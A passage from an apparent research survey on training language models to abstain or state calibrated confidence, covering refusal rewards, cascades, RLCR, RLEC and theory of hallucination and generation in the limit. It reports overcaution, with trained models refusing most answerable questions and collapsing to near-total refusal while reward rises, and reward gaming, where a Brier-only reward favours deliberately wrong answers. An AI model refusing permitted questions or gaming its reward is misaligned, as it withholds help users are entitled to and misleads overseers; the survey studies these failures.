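Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with a penalty for wrong answers and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read. Its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. It still answered about 63% of the questions. A two-valued reward, which treats abstentions and wrong answers alike, gave 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong. Compared with that reward, the penalty led to about 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

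In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep TruthRL's rewards but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts that didn't abstain. In the example, p is 1/6, so each abstention gains 0.67. If five of the six answers had been right, each abstention would have lost 0.67. They adjust the advantage instead of the reward because a higher reward for abstaining also raises the group's average reward, so training reinforces the rare right answers to hard questions less strongly.

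TIAR's improvement over TruthRL was small. Its score for abstaining on the right questions was higher than TruthRL's on 17 of the 31 test sets in AbstentionBench. That is close to what chance would produce, and each method had only one training run.

### Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

Training usually reduced errors on unfamiliar subjects too, but its effect on right answers varied widely. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 16.8 points compared with the untrained model, while KARL raised it by 1.9. Per 100 questions, KARL gave 18.7 more right answers and 5.5 more errors than the three-valued reward, a much better ratio of added right answers to added errors than on the search queries used in training. On a varied set of reasoning problems, the three-valued reward reduced right answers from 64.3% to 53.4%, and KARL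 to 62.5%.

The fine-tuning method R-Tuning transferred far worse. It declined 87.8% of the science questions, most of which the untrained model had answered correctly. Reinforcement learning can also make a model over-cautious, but it did less damage here.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on short medical questions and tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe whole patient cases. With λ = 2, the model was right on 75.5% of the short questions it answered and 72.8% of the patient cases it answered, so its reliability mostly carried over. But it answered only 21% of the short questions and 26% of the cases, and the share of all cases it answered correctly fell from 52.5% to 18.9%.

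The λ = 2 model was also worse at choosing which questions to decline than it was in mathematics. The λ = 0 model was right on 43.6% of the short questions that the λ = 2 model declined, not far below its 50.1% overall. This may be because a failed calculation often produces a visible contradiction, while a misremembered fact may seem no different from a correct one.

After training on data in which 10% of the mathematics problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. The model appeared to have learned a more general skill, but the test contained no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%.

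### Passing the question on

Abstaining does less harm when someone or something else can answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model stop partway through its reasoning, treats the reward for abstaining as the value of this fallback. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and handing the question to an expert is worth 0.7 points after the expert's fee. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 85%, compared with 50% if abstaining earned nothing.

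Reinforced Hesitation produces models that differ in how readily they abstain, so one can serve as a fallback for another. A "cascade" starts with the model that abstains most readily and, after each abstention, moves to one that abstains less readily. The results on MATH were as follows:

| Models asked, in order of λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 1.00 |
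| 10, 5 | 82.62% | 5.37% | 12.01% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.69% | 6.23% | 7.08% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.54% | 6.86% | 4.60% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 89.97% | 9.96% | 0.07% | 1.58 |

The full cascade recovers all the right answers that the λ = 10 model withheld, but it also brings back most of the errors. The last model adds 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones per 100 problems, so querying it is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model does slightly better than the full cascade, with 91.05% right and 8.87% wrong, but needs ten times as many queries.

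Each cascade also performs much like its last model alone. With a single query, the λ = 1 model gets 87.61% right and 6.25% wrong, close to the four-model cascade. The earlier models are mainly useful for judging reliability, since a user can trust an answer more if it came from the λ = 10 model.

Asking the same model again sometimes works better. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model solved 77.5% on its first attempt. When the researchers repeated the question after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, it solved 92.5% and declined 0.5%. The λ = 0 model reached 88% with majority voting. Repetition can help with a puzzle because a new attempt may follow a different line of reasoning, but it is much less likely to help with a birthday the model never learned.

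A model that is missing facts needs new information. *MASH* (2026) lowers a model's reward each time it uses a search tool, so that the model searches only when it can't answer from memory. A search request then counts as an abstention, and a designer can either run the search or report "I don't know". On questions that require combining several facts, MASH's accuracy was 7.6% higher than that of earlier methods for efficient searching. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) has the model ask the user instead, rewarding it both for declining an unanswerable question and for identifying the missing information.

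A search can also fail, and the model must then decide again whether to answer. Zhang and colleagues address this by basing the reward for refusing on how often the model could previously answer each question, and by lowering it whenever refusals become too common. Applied to the model trained on example searches, this method reduced wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%, and right answers only from 55.2% to 52.9%. With a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing, wrong answers were about as common, at 27.3%, but right answers were less common, at 48.8%.

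Search can also make models less cautious, as further searches did on DeclineCraft. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The models often kept searching when no answer existed, then answered instead of abstaining.

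## Training a confidence report instead of a refusal

A model trained with one fixed penalty for errors learns one level of caution, so a user who wants a different level usually needs a different model. Alternatively, developers can train the model to answer every question and state its confidence, and whoever deploys it can hide answers that fall below a confidence threshold. The threshold still withholds some correct answers, but changing it requires no retraining. Because the model always answers, any lost ability shows up directly in its accuracy. Decoupled uncertainty learning separated the predicted label from the uncertainty warning in image classifiers for much the same reason.

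### Scoring a stated confidence

A scoring rule grades a model's stated confidence q against whether its answer was right. The rule is proper if the model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, and strictly proper if any other stated confidence gives a worse expected score. The usual example is the Brier score, a penalty of (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

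Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right about a question.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For a true chance p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between q and a, and the expected penalty for the model in the example would be 0.42 if it honestly stated 0.7 but only 0.30 if it claimed certainty.

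### Why accuracy needs its own reward

Even when a model reports its confidence accurately, the first term of the penalty, p(1 − p), remains. On a hard question with p = 0.3, that term is 0.21. The model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on the Brier score alone rewards lower accuracy on every question where p is below one half.

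Che and colleagues address this by adding α points for each right answer. An honest model's expected reward is then αp − p(1 − p), where p is its chance of answering correctly. With α = 1 this simplifies to p², so greater accuracy raises the expected reward, but only slightly on hard questions. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 points. With α = 2 the same improvement adds 0.13. They recommend any α above 1, because at exactly 1 the incentive to improve disappears as p approaches 0.

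Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use α = 1 and prove that the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. They note that this result fails for the logarithmic score, which is also proper but has no upper limit on its penalty. Under that score, a model that has a 0.3 chance of being right and reports 0.3 would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 points, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

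### How refusal can spread to easy questions

The case for training a report rests partly on what can go wrong when training a refusal. Che and colleagues analyze a model that first chooses whether to answer or decline, under the three-valued reward with error penalty λ. An "anchor" also penalizes it for drifting from the original model, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The collapse happens in four steps:

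1. **Answering everything loses points on average.** Suppose λ is 4, and the model has a 0.95 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.2 chance on the rest. Answering earns 0.75 points on an easy question and loses 3 on a hard one, for an average of −1.125.
2. **The same parameters control the decision on both kinds of question.** Lowering the probability of answering everywhere stops the losses quickly, so training pushes in that direction.
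3. **The reward stops teaching.** If the model answers with probability s, the reward's push on the decision is proportional to s(1 − s). This is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.001 once the model answers one question in a thousand. It then hardly ever collects the points available on easy questions.
4. **The anchor fades too.** Its pull contains the same factor. If the original model answered 88% of questions, the anchor's pull (before weighting) is about 0.5 when the model answers half of them and 0.009 when it answers one in a thousand, even though the model has by then moved much further.

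During this process the average reward rises from −1.125 towards 0, so a developer watching the training curve would see an improvement.

All of the first three conditions matter. If each question had its own parameter, each decision would settle close to Chow's rule. If answering everything gained points on average, there would be no general push towards refusal. Taking the KL divergence in the opposite direction would put an infinite penalty on never answering, which would keep the answer rate above some floor. Standard reinforcement learning for language models uses the direction whose effect fades as answers become rare. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, fades in the same way.

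### The collapse in a working model

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They mixed questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong, in proportions that made answering every question a losing strategy. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering.

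In all three training runs, the median probability of answering 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had lost almost none of its ability on these questions, even though it was withholding nearly every right answer.

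In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the anchor and the same random choices. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which shows that the reward signal from the hard questions drove the collapse. At the end of training, the reward gradient was 0 in the collapsed model, compared with 108 in the control, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

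A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended differently. When offered the option to abstain, this model began by answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering fell to about 0.0001 by step 10 and stayed near there for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many answerable questions. The control's probability of answering rose to 0.93 within the first ten steps, and it soon answered everything.

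The theory allows for this escape but predicts that it can take an extremely long time. The conditions it identifies are necessary for collapse but don't guarantee it in any real training run. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model that answered every MATH problem would have averaged −0.20 points at λ = 10, yet the model trained with that penalty answered about two-thirds of them. The logic-puzzle model that never recovered at λ = 20 was trained without a KL anchor, so a fading anchor can't be the only reason models get stuck.

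GRPO adds a separate problem. If a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. Once answers become this rare, the model trains as if λ were 1, and raising the penalty has no effect. With an intended penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.82, but training favors answering whenever that chance is above 0.5.

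### Moving the threshold out of training

Che and colleagues then trained the same models to answer every question. The reward was 2 points for a right answer plus the Brier score on a confidence report. They applied the threshold only after training. Because the model can't refuse during training, it keeps getting feedback on its answers.

In the 1.5B model, coverage after thresholding rose from 0.47 to about 0.8 across three runs, while accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. The Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7B run ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier penalty of 0.05.

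The direction is encouraging, but the smaller model's reports were still poor. A model that is right 69% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.69 for every answer gets a Brier penalty of 0.21. The smaller model's penalty of 0.22 suggests that its reports did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to how they measured confidence. They used a simple linear function of the model's internal state before it answered, rather than asking the model to state its confidence in words.

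They also found that a proper score alone does not protect against collapse. A designer who cares only about answers above the threshold might score every report below it the same. In a simulation, this brought back a region where the model got no learning signal. Reports moved to the threshold, and the deployed system did somewhat worse at every anchor strength tested. The full Brier score avoids this because it always scores a report of 0.1 differently from one of 0.3, even if neither leads to an answer.

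### RLCR: stating confidence in words

Damani and colleagues trained models to write out their confidence, using a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, answers it, discusses its uncertainty, and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence.

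They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either competition mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from some HotpotQA questions, leaving too little evidence to answer them. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and with a second full-size model trained to judge the first model's answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. "Other subjects" is an average over several datasets not used in training.

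| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
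| Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary, with second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The models had to answer every question, so these accuracies directly test for lost ability. On familiar questions, RLCR was within a point of ordinary training. On other subjects, it was 2.3 points better after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points worse after training on mathematics, so the results show no consistent loss.

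The last row does show a loss. In a warm-up before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned that model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved everywhere, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 7.1 points compared with RLCR alone. Damani and colleagues suspect the warm-up made the model forget some of what it knew. RLCR alone taught the model to report confidence with much less damage, so this loss was avoidable.

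RLCR also improved the ranking of answers by confidence, which rescaling confidence usually can't do. On other subjects, the model trained on HotpotQA had a 0.68 chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training. Without the written analysis, calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere, but stayed far below the error after ordinary training.

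But an error of 0.21 is large for anyone setting a threshold. Suppose a model's reported confidence is 0.85 on a set of unfamiliar questions, but only 64% of its answers are correct. With λ = 4 the threshold is 0.8, so the system shows all these answers and loses an average of 0.8 points per answer. Damani and colleagues found that the remaining errors tended towards overconfidence. Across repeated attempts at the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1.

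### Putting the target in the prompt

A model trained to refuse could match this flexibility if it adjusted its caution to a threshold stated in the prompt. Earlier attempts to train this had mostly failed, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong. Each wrong response has an advantage of −1.73 whether the prompt's penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn from such a group to behave differently under the two prompts.

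Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's average but skips the division. In the example, each wrong response then has an advantage of −1.5 at a penalty of 1 and −7.5 at a penalty of 9. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches certainty, so a few high-target prompts can dominate training. For a target t, RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t) raised to a power b. Because the rewards are scaled equally, the confidence at which answering becomes better than abstaining stays the same. The power rises from 0 to 1 over training, so the model gets a strong signal about the target at first and trains more stably later. With b fixed at 1, the model did not respond to the target, and with b fixed at 0, its abstention rate swung sharply.

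The diagnosis doesn't explain every earlier failure. The only model in *Honesty over Accuracy* that was given its penalty in the prompt was also trained without the division, yet it barely adjusted how often it abstained.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on mathematics and HotpotQA, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The table compares RLEC with ordinary training and with RLCR. For RLCR, the researchers hid any answer whose stated confidence was below the target. "Shortfall" is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions missed the target. The score, averaged over ten targets, gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

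| Model | Method | Forced-answer accuracy | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B | Ordinary | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Neither method lowered forced-answer accuracy by more than a point, so refusal training did little harm on a measure that most experiments on learned refusal omit. The reward may have helped, because the target was 0 for about a tenth of the training prompts. On those prompts, abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer, so the model kept practicing how to answer.

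These totals pool all the test questions, so they don't show the models' weakness on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of hard factual questions, the 30B RLEC model's accuracy fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average. RLCR did no better. The two training sets consist of reasoning problems and reading passages, so the models had little practice at judging whether they remembered a fact.

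### Refusals against reports

In theory, a perfectly calibrated report and a perfectly trained refusal lead to the same decisions. He et al. prove that the RLCR reward equals twice the refusal score added up over every target from 0 to 1. Suppose a model states 0.8 confidence in an answer that is right. It would have answered at every target t up to 0.8, earning 1 − t each time, which adds up to 0.48. Twice that is 0.96, which matches the RLCR reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty of 0.04.

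RLCR therefore trains a model for all levels of caution at once, while a fixed penalty trains it for one. A model trained with a fixed penalty might score higher at that penalty, and *Honesty over Accuracy* found that it did. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR-style model on the same MATH problems as their refusal models and set its threshold by Chow's rule. The last column shows how many more points per 100 problems the refusal model scored.

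| λ | Threshold | Report: right | Report: wrong | Refusal: right | Refusal: wrong | Refusal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | +18.6 |

The refusal models scored higher whenever errors lost points, but some of their lead came from where the confidence thresholds were set. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 withheld another 41 answers per 100 problems. About 92% of those were right, slightly more than the 91% that made them worth giving. With λ = 10, keeping the threshold at 0.83 would have cut the refusal model's lead from 18.6 points to about 12. With λ = 2, a threshold of 0.50 would have cut it from 4.4 points to about 1. A designer can find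 such threshold adjustments by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on a sample of questions.

The refusal models stay ahead even with those corrections. They also had an advantage in the setup, since each of the five penalties had its own model with a separately chosen point to stop training, while a single RLCR model was used for all five. He and colleagues compared one RLEC model with one RLCR model and found nearly equal results on mathematics at 30B, with RLCR very slightly ahead on the two harder tests. RLEC's overall lead came mainly from HotpotQA and factual questions. When the researchers plotted error rates against coverage, the two curves almost coincided, which suggests the methods rank answers about equally well and differ mostly in where they stop answering.

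Confidence reports can also be too coarse for fine control over abstention. In tests by He and colleagues, RLCR's reports came only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would not have changed when it abstained. RLEC's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly when the researchers raised the target in steps of 0.01.

### What does a stated confidence measure?

A deeper objection is that a stated confidence may itself be a kind of decision about whether to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight widely used models without special training. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told about a later choice. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

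Stated confidence predicted the later choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC gap of 0.16. Kumaran's measure, the probability a model gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, predicted both about equally well.

If a model withdraws every answer below some confidence, its confidence will predict the withdrawals better than the errors, even if it contains only evidence about correctness. Because the gap alone therefore proves little, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision to withdraw, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

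Measurements of Gemma 4 31B's internal activity are consistent with this. Right after the model answered, before it was told it could withdraw the answer, this activity predicted whether it would do so with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing the activity along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

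This is strong evidence against treating an ordinary model's stated confidence as its chance of being right. It is weaker evidence against training a report, because none of the eight models was trained with a reward that compared its confidence with whether its answer was correct. Kumaran suggests that ordinary training may reward a cautious or confident style without tying it to correctness. RLCR does reward confidence that matches correctness, and on HotpotQA it raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.54 in the untrained model to 0.69. Repeating the two-stage test on an RLCR model would show whether the extra component shrinks or remains while the estimate improves.

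### How far the results conflict

Refusal training can fail badly under certain conditions, as in the collapse experiment, but when it succeeds it can beat a confidence report, as in the MATH comparison. On present evidence, a report is the safer choice when errors are penalized so heavily that answering everything would lose points, or when the penalty may change after training. A trained refusal may do better at one known penalty, provided the developer checks forced-answer accuracy and monitors the answer rate on easy questions, since the reward can rise even during a collapse.

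The evidence for collapse is also narrow. Che and colleagues used one model family, short factual questions and training mixtures designed to make answering every question a losing strategy. They did only one run of each kind on the larger model. Their models chose between two fixed markers at the start of each response, whereas most deployed models can reason first and refuse in their own words. The other training experiments described here also used Qwen models. Nobody has yet trained a free-form refusal and a written confidence report on the same unfavorable mixture. Doing so would test both the collapse and its repair under more ordinary conditions.

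## Generating new text: avoiding falsehood and covering what is true

A model that answers questions can be cautious by declining some of them, but a model that writes new statements can be cautious only by restricting itself to safe ones, so it leaves out other true statements. Theorists use "validity" for avoiding falsehoods and "breadth" for covering what is true. Hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, is a failure of validity. When breadth fails, the model suffers mode collapse and keeps to a small part of what it could correctly say.

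### Learning to generate from examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe generation as a game. They define a "language" as any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements in some notation. An adversary picks one language from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates and shows its strings one at a time, so that every string in it eventually appears. After each example, the generator prints a string that the adversary hasn't shown, and receives no feedback on whether it belongs to the language. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string it prints belongs to the language.

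A harder task is to name the true set. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible in general, even for simple lists of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list. Their algorithm, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes, does the following at step t:

1. Discard every candidate that lacks one of the examples shown so far.
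2. Go through the remaining candidates in order and keep each one that lies entirely inside all the earlier ones that remain.
3. Among the first t candidates on the list, take the last one kept and print a new string from it.

Only finitely many candidates come before the true set on the list. Each one that doesn't contain the whole true set lacks some string that the adversary will show, so the algorithm eventually discards it. Once all of these are gone, the algorithm keeps the true set, and every candidate it keeps from later on the list lies inside the true set. Anything it prints from those candidates is valid.

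Suppose the true set is either all integers or all integers up to some unknown limit n. The list starts with "all integers", followed by "limit 1", "limit 2" and so on. If the largest example so far is 7, the algorithm keeps "all integers" and "limit 7", which is eighth on the list. Before step 8, it may print 12, which could be wrong. From step 8 on, it prints unseen integers up to 7 until a larger example appears.

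A generator that prints only new negative numbers is even safer, since it never makes an error. But it omits every positive number, including those below 7 that must be valid. No method can tell from the examples whether 8 is valid, because they fit a limit of 7, a limit of 8 and no limit equally well. The same problem recurs with each new largest number.

### Why full coverage is often impossible

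Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator could eventually produce every valid string and no invalid ones. They prove that for any collection whose true set can't be identified from examples, no generator in a very broad class can do this. The class includes every model that writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The proof shows that if a generator's possible outputs matched the true set exactly, one could compare them with the candidates and identify the true one, which Gold's result rules out.

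Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a version that applies to every generator, using a mirror image of the integer example. They imagine that the examples stop at some point and the generator continues alone. Its later output, together with everything already shown or printed, must then cover the whole true set, with only finitely many errors. The adversary can defeat any generator in the integer example:

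1. It shows numbers as if the limit were 1. The generator must eventually reach a point where, left alone, it would print only finitely many numbers above 1, because otherwise it would fail if the limit really were 1.
2. The adversary then shows 2 and continues as if the limit were 2, until the generator again confines itself in the same way.
3. It repeats this with 3, 4 and every later number, adding more negative numbers each time.

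The adversary eventually shows every integer, so the true set is all the integers. Yet the generator repeatedly reaches a point where it would miss infinitely many positive numbers if the examples stopped. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that even a randomized generator can't guarantee success with a probability above one half.

Kalavasis and colleagues found that the task remains impossible for the same collections even if the generator may omit any finite number of valid strings. This result assumes that the generator eventually settles on a fixed set of outputs.

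The obstacle disappears if the adversary also gives negative examples, which are numbers outside the set, labelled as invalid. The generator can assume no limit until it receives a negative example, and then place the limit just below the smallest invalid number shown. If the true limit is 20, the generator's limit is correct from the time the adversary labels 21 as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that negative examples make full, valid coverage possible for every countable collection (one that can be written as a list). They suggest that human feedback on a language model's errors could play this role. But the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of labelled examples, and reviewers can check only a small part of what a model might write.

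### How much can a valid generator cover?

Full coverage is a strict standard. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) instead measure the fraction of the true set that a generator prints over the whole game. They list the true set in a fixed order and compute the share of the first N strings that the generator ever prints. The lower density is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that the order determines which strings count as early or important.

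The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have a density of zero. Suppose the true set is either all positive whole numbers, or the numbers from 1 to n, for some n, plus every power of ten. If the adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on, showing each number twice, the algorithm soon prints only powers of ten. These are valid in either case, but only seven of the first million positive whole numbers are powers of ten.

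A generator can cover much more by taking a few risks. Whenever the adversary shows a new largest number that isn't a power of ten, the generator could print the number after it. If there is a limit, the new largest numbers eventually stop, and the generator makes at most one error. If there is no limit and the adversary shows every second number, the generator prints the ones in between, about half of the set. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which apply to generators that must cover everything even if the examples stop. Without new examples, this generator would go back to printing powers of ten.

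No generator can guarantee a density above one half, because the adversary can always show the earliest string that neither player has used. Kleinberg and Wei first showed that, for every countable collection, a generator can guarantee a density of one eighth and eventually stop making errors. Later the same year, they raised the guarantee to one half in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025).

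Their later paper also covers an adversary that permanently withholds part of the true set, much as real training text omits most true statements. If the part shown has density α in the whole true set, the generator's output can achieve a density of at least α/2 in that set, or 0.2 when α = 0.4. The theorem doesn't establish how much of this output lies outside the part shown, so it doesn't measure extrapolation to omitted kinds of statements.

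These guarantees also set no time limit for the generator. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, count a string only if the generator prints it before a deadline, with earlier deadlines for strings nearer the start of the order. They prove that for some collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero under any deadlines. In the powers-of-ten example, a cautious generator waits for evidence that new numbers are valid, and the adversary can repeat old numbers until the deadlines for many of the new ones have passed.

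The remedy is to keep taking risks, but less and less often. Suppose the string in position i must be printed by step i². The generator could print a risky string at each of steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If all of these strings are invalid, it makes about 100 errors in its first 10,000 outputs (1%) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%). Ganju and colleagues prove that an error rate slightly above this level restores a density of one half for every countable collection, while a rate far below it leaves some collections with a density of zero. If the deadlines grow only in proportion to i, allowing increasingly rare errors isn't enough to restore that density.

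In this setting, allowing a small, shrinking share of errors therefore greatly increases coverage. The tradeoff between errors and coverage varies between collections. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every error rate and density, some collection allows that combination but no stricter one. It leaves open when a generator can increase its coverage by accepting a higher error rate.

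### Facts that appear once

The theorems so far concern a worst-case adversary. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, instead study training text drawn at random. They assume that every document is true and states at most one "arbitrary" fact, one that no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Their bound uses the missing mass, the share of new documents that will state a fact absent from the training text. Suppose the training text has a million posts, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears in no other post. If we set aside one post at random, its fact has a 20% chance of being missing from the rest. A new post is in nearly the same position, so the missing mass should also be about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of documents.

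Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it produces pieces of information about as often as real text does. Such a model must devote about 20% of its output to facts it hasn't seen. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all of that 20% will be false. Under an assumption that no unseen fact is far more likely than the others, they prove that with 99% probability

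false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n,

where the first two terms are rates and n is the number of documents. With n = 1,000,000, perfect calibration and one true fact for every 100,000 possible false ones, a calibrated model must produce false facts at least 20% − 0.3% − 0.7% = 19% of the time.

This cause of error doesn't apply to every kind of fact. Titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so few appear only once. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Models do make mistakes with both, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why they must, and better designs could prevent these mistakes.

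In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues connect these errors to classification by showing that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Any language model can be used to classify strings by accepting as valid those to which it gives a high enough probability. If this classifier mislabels 10% of an equal mix of valid strings and random errors, at least about 20% of the model's own output must be wrong, provided that the model is calibrated and invalid strings greatly outnumber valid ones.

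"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also extends the lower bound on errors to questions and "I don't know" responses. A birthday question, for example, has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays stated only once, a calibrated model must be wrong on at least about 18% of questions.

A model can avoid the errors this bound implies by abstaining, because the bound subtracts miscalibration. Suppose the training text always states a date, and 20% of new questions concern people whose birthdays it omits. A model that answers the other 80% from memory and outputs "I don't know" for the rest makes no errors. Its miscalibration is about 20%, because it abstains on 20% of questions where real text would give a date, and subtracting this reduces the bound to about zero. Abstaining loses almost no correct answers, since guessing the unknown birthdays would add about one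 right answer per 1,800 questions, along with about 360 wrong ones.

A model that abstains can still be calibrated in the more usual sense that its confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which are trained to imitate text but not yet to behave as assistants. Later training can teach abstention, although benchmarks that reward guessing discourage it.

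### One mechanism for right and wrong inferences

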